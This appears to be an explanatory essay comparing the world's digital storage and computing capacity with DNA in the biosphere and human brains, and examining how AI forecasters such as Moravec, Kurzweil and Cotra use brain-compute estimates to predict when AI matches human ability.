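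Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, used one genome per person instead. They estimated that the world stored 5 zettabytes in 2014, 500 times as much as the genomes of everyone alive. This comparison is more sensible, although any two people's genomes are about 99.9 percent the same. The 5 zettabytes look too high, because their stated growth rate of 30 to 38 percent a year would raise the 2007 total to only 1.9 to 2.8 zettabytes by 2014. They also write that digital storage vastly exceeds the DNA of one adult, but the 2011 article they cite found the opposite.

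Comparing stored data with human memory is harder still. Gillings and colleagues use 10^12 bytes per brain, which roughly matched digital storage per person in 2014. Bilski gives 10^13 to 10^15 bytes, assuming a few bits per synapse. He also cites experiments in which people memorised about two bits a second, which adds up to 600 megabytes over 75 years. World storage at the end of 2025 was about 1.3 terabytes per person. That is about 2,000 times the total from the memorisation experiments, but less than a seven-hundredth of Bilski's upper estimate of what synapses might hold.

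### Estimates for all life

Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) estimated in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* that all living things contain 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, give or take 3.6 × 10^37. They multiplied the number of cells in each group of organisms by the group's average genome size. Bacteria and other single-celled organisms without a nucleus have about 5 × 10^30 cells with 3.2 million base pairs each, or 1.6 × 10^37 in total. Plants have far fewer cells but much larger genomes, and contribute 3.6 × 10^37. Animals add less than 1 percent.

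The plant figure is the weak point, because it comes from dividing plant biomass by the mass of a typical cell. Much of that biomass is wood, and most wood cells are dead and have lost their DNA. In the other direction, the estimate counts one copy of the genome per plant cell, while the plants in the genome database average 2.9. (The article also gives the number of plant cells as 2.4 × 10^28, four times what its DNA total implies. Landenmark and colleagues probably added up their four biomass estimates there instead of averaging them.)

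They checked the total in two other ways. Measured concentrations of DNA in water and soil imply 2.5 × 10^37 base pairs. Assuming that DNA makes up 3 percent of the world's 2,000 billion tonnes of organic carbon gives 5.9 × 10^37. The second check is less convincing now, because a more recent census, used by Kurian (2025) in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, found only about 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things. At 3 percent, that would be 1.6 × 10^37 base pairs, just below the bottom of the published range.

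Landenmark and colleagues count every base pair as a separate piece of information, even in clones. They argue that each organism interacts with its surroundings in its own way, and that a species dies out if too few individuals remain. Both points are true and are reasons to care about the number of organisms, but they don't make the second copy of a genome new information. Counting only distinct genes, an alternative the article mentions, would give a far smaller total.

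They also calculated a speed for the biosphere. When a cell uses a gene, an enzyme moves along the DNA and copies it into RNA at about 30 bases a second. Multiplying this rate by the number of bases in all the DNA on Earth gives 1.6 × 10^39 "nucleotide operations per second". But 30 bases a second is the speed of one enzyme, so the total would be right only if every base were copied 30 times a second. There isn't enough energy for that. According to Kurian, the enzyme uses roughly 0.2 electronvolts, or 3 × 10^-20 joules, per step. The biosphere would therefore need 5 × 10^19 watts, about 300 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Plants and other photosynthesisers store roughly 10^14 watts as food for themselves and everything else. Even if all of that went into copying DNA, it would be enough for only about 3 × 10^33 bases a second.

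Gillings and colleagues converted the DNA total to 1.3 × 10^37 bytes and predicted that digital storage would match it in about 110 years. That requires growth of 38 percent a year, the top of their range. At 30 percent it would take 135 years. At the 15 percent that shipments have averaged since 2012, storage would match the DNA total about 250 years from now. Today's hardware could never store that much, because the one-terabyte memory cards needed, at about a quarter of a gram each, would together weigh 4 percent as much as the Moon.

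*Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) compares rates of communication instead of storage. It estimates that the biosphere transmits about 10^24 bits per second, perhaps a billion times the rate for technology. That implies about 10^15 bits per second for technology, which is close to Hilbert and López's figures for 2007, when broadcasting alone delivered about 5 × 10^14. IDC's broader count of data created or copied in 2025 averages 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 20 million.

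Kurian's estimate is the largest. He proposes that all organisms whose cells have a nucleus could have performed at most 10^60 operations in Earth's history. Earlier estimates counted only nerve impulses. By his calculation, all the neurons in all animals could manage 10^25 operations a second if each fired 1,000 times a second. He instead counts protein fibres found in nearly all such cells, in which groups of molecules can share a single particle of ultraviolet light and release it very quickly:

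5 × 10^26 cells × 100 fibres × 10^13 operations per second = 5 × 10^41

Over the age of the Earth, this comes to about 7 × 10^58 operations. Kurian rounds this up generously to 10^60 and notes that the result is close to the age of the universe divided by the shortest meaningful unit of time in physics, but the match depends on the rounding.

Kurian's experiments showed that the fibres emit light in this way, but not that cells calculate with it. Such calculation would also need far too much energy. He puts the fibres' light pulses in the range of microwatts. If every fibre on Earth gave off one microwatt continuously, life would need more than 250,000 times the sunlight that reaches the planet. He calculates that a single human brain working at the maximum rate would need up to 100,000 watts, compared with the 20 it uses. His figure for life's computing capacity may be a valid upper bound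 on what physics permits, but life's energy supply sets a much lower limit.

He compares it with at most 10^36 operations by all computers in two years, which assumes 10 billion machines each doing 10^18 operations per second. The combined rate is deliberately too high, at about 250,000 times the 8-bit peak of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If computing doubled every two years, machines would need 160 years to match his total for life.

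### How forecasters use the ratios

Forecasters have mostly compared a brain with the computing power one buyer can afford. Moravec estimated the brain at 10^14 instructions per second and predicted in 1998 that cheap computers would match it in the 2020s. Kurzweil estimated it at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on average AI chips bought about 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, which is about 1.8 times Moravec's figure and a hundredth of Kurzweil's.

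Moravec predicted when one cheap computer would match a human brain. Gillings and colleagues confuse this with a forecast about all the world's computers when they write, citing him, that information technology overtook a single human "a decade earlier than predicted". By Moravec's figure for the brain, the world's general-purpose computers had passed one brain by 1986, when they reached 3 × 10^14 instructions per second.

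Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy asked how much computing it would take to *train* an AI system that could transform the economy. She used several "biological anchors", two of which show how far apart the answers are. The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^24 FLOP

The evolution anchor is the computing done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 160 billion years to perform that many operations. Other anchors base the size of the AI model on the brain and the amount of training on experience with neural networks. Cotra weighted the anchors and calculated when a developer could afford the training, using projections of spending, hardware prices and software improvements. Her median date was around 2050, and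 in 2022 she revised it to about 2040.

Large errors in the ratio cause smaller errors in the date, as long as growth is fast. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that new AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold disagreement about the brain shifts the date by ten years. At the 25 percent a year that AI Impacts used for most of its projections, the same disagreement would shift the date by 41 years.

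Hilbert's forecast in Scientific American shows the same effect. He expected the world's computers to match all human brains combined by the end of the century. With his figure of 10^17 per brain and growth of 61 percent a year, they would do so around 2046. Using 10^14 instead moves the date only 15 years earlier, to about 2031.

### Whether equal hardware means equal ability

Hardware alone isn't sufficient for human ability, because somebody also has to write or train the software. By the corrected count, the world's computers in 2007 had the computing capacity of tens of thousands of brains, but no program of the time could hold a sensible conversation. Training Google's PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the lifetime anchor at 10^15 FLOP/s, but PaLM couldn't do everything an adult can. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 1,000 times that anchor, or about nine times the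 anchor if a brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s.

Matching the brain's computing power isn't necessary either, at least for particular skills. A pocket calculator beats anyone at long division. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the brain's computing power by Moravec's estimate. Brains evolved under constraints that engineers don't face, so a program might match them with much less arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, made a broader objection to Cotra's method in 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that an AI system with human abilities must use 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect such a system to need about as much computing as the brain.

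Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the anchors mainly for putting bounds on the date. The brain is proof that some process reaches human ability with a limited amount of computing. If engineers can find software at least as efficient, the brain estimate is an upper limit on the hardware they need. Cheaper computing also helps them search for such software, since AI developers find better methods largely by training and testing many models.

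Chip prices let us express that limit as a cost. An H100 that costs $25,000 and lasts four years works out to about 70 cents an hour. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 2.5 of them, or roughly $1.80 an hour. At that rate, 10^13 FLOP/s costs about 2 cents an hour and 10^17 costs about $180. Epoch AI warns that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers and data centres, and electricity is also extra. Still, the difference between $1.80 and $180 an hour could determine whether such a system would be cheaper than hiring a person.

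Electricity limits how many such systems could run at once. With hardware as efficient as that in OpenAI's Abilene data centre, 8 billion H100e would draw about 8,400 gigawatts, 2.6 times the world's average electricity use in 2025. If each human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, they would match 8 billion brains, which run on about 160 gigawatts.
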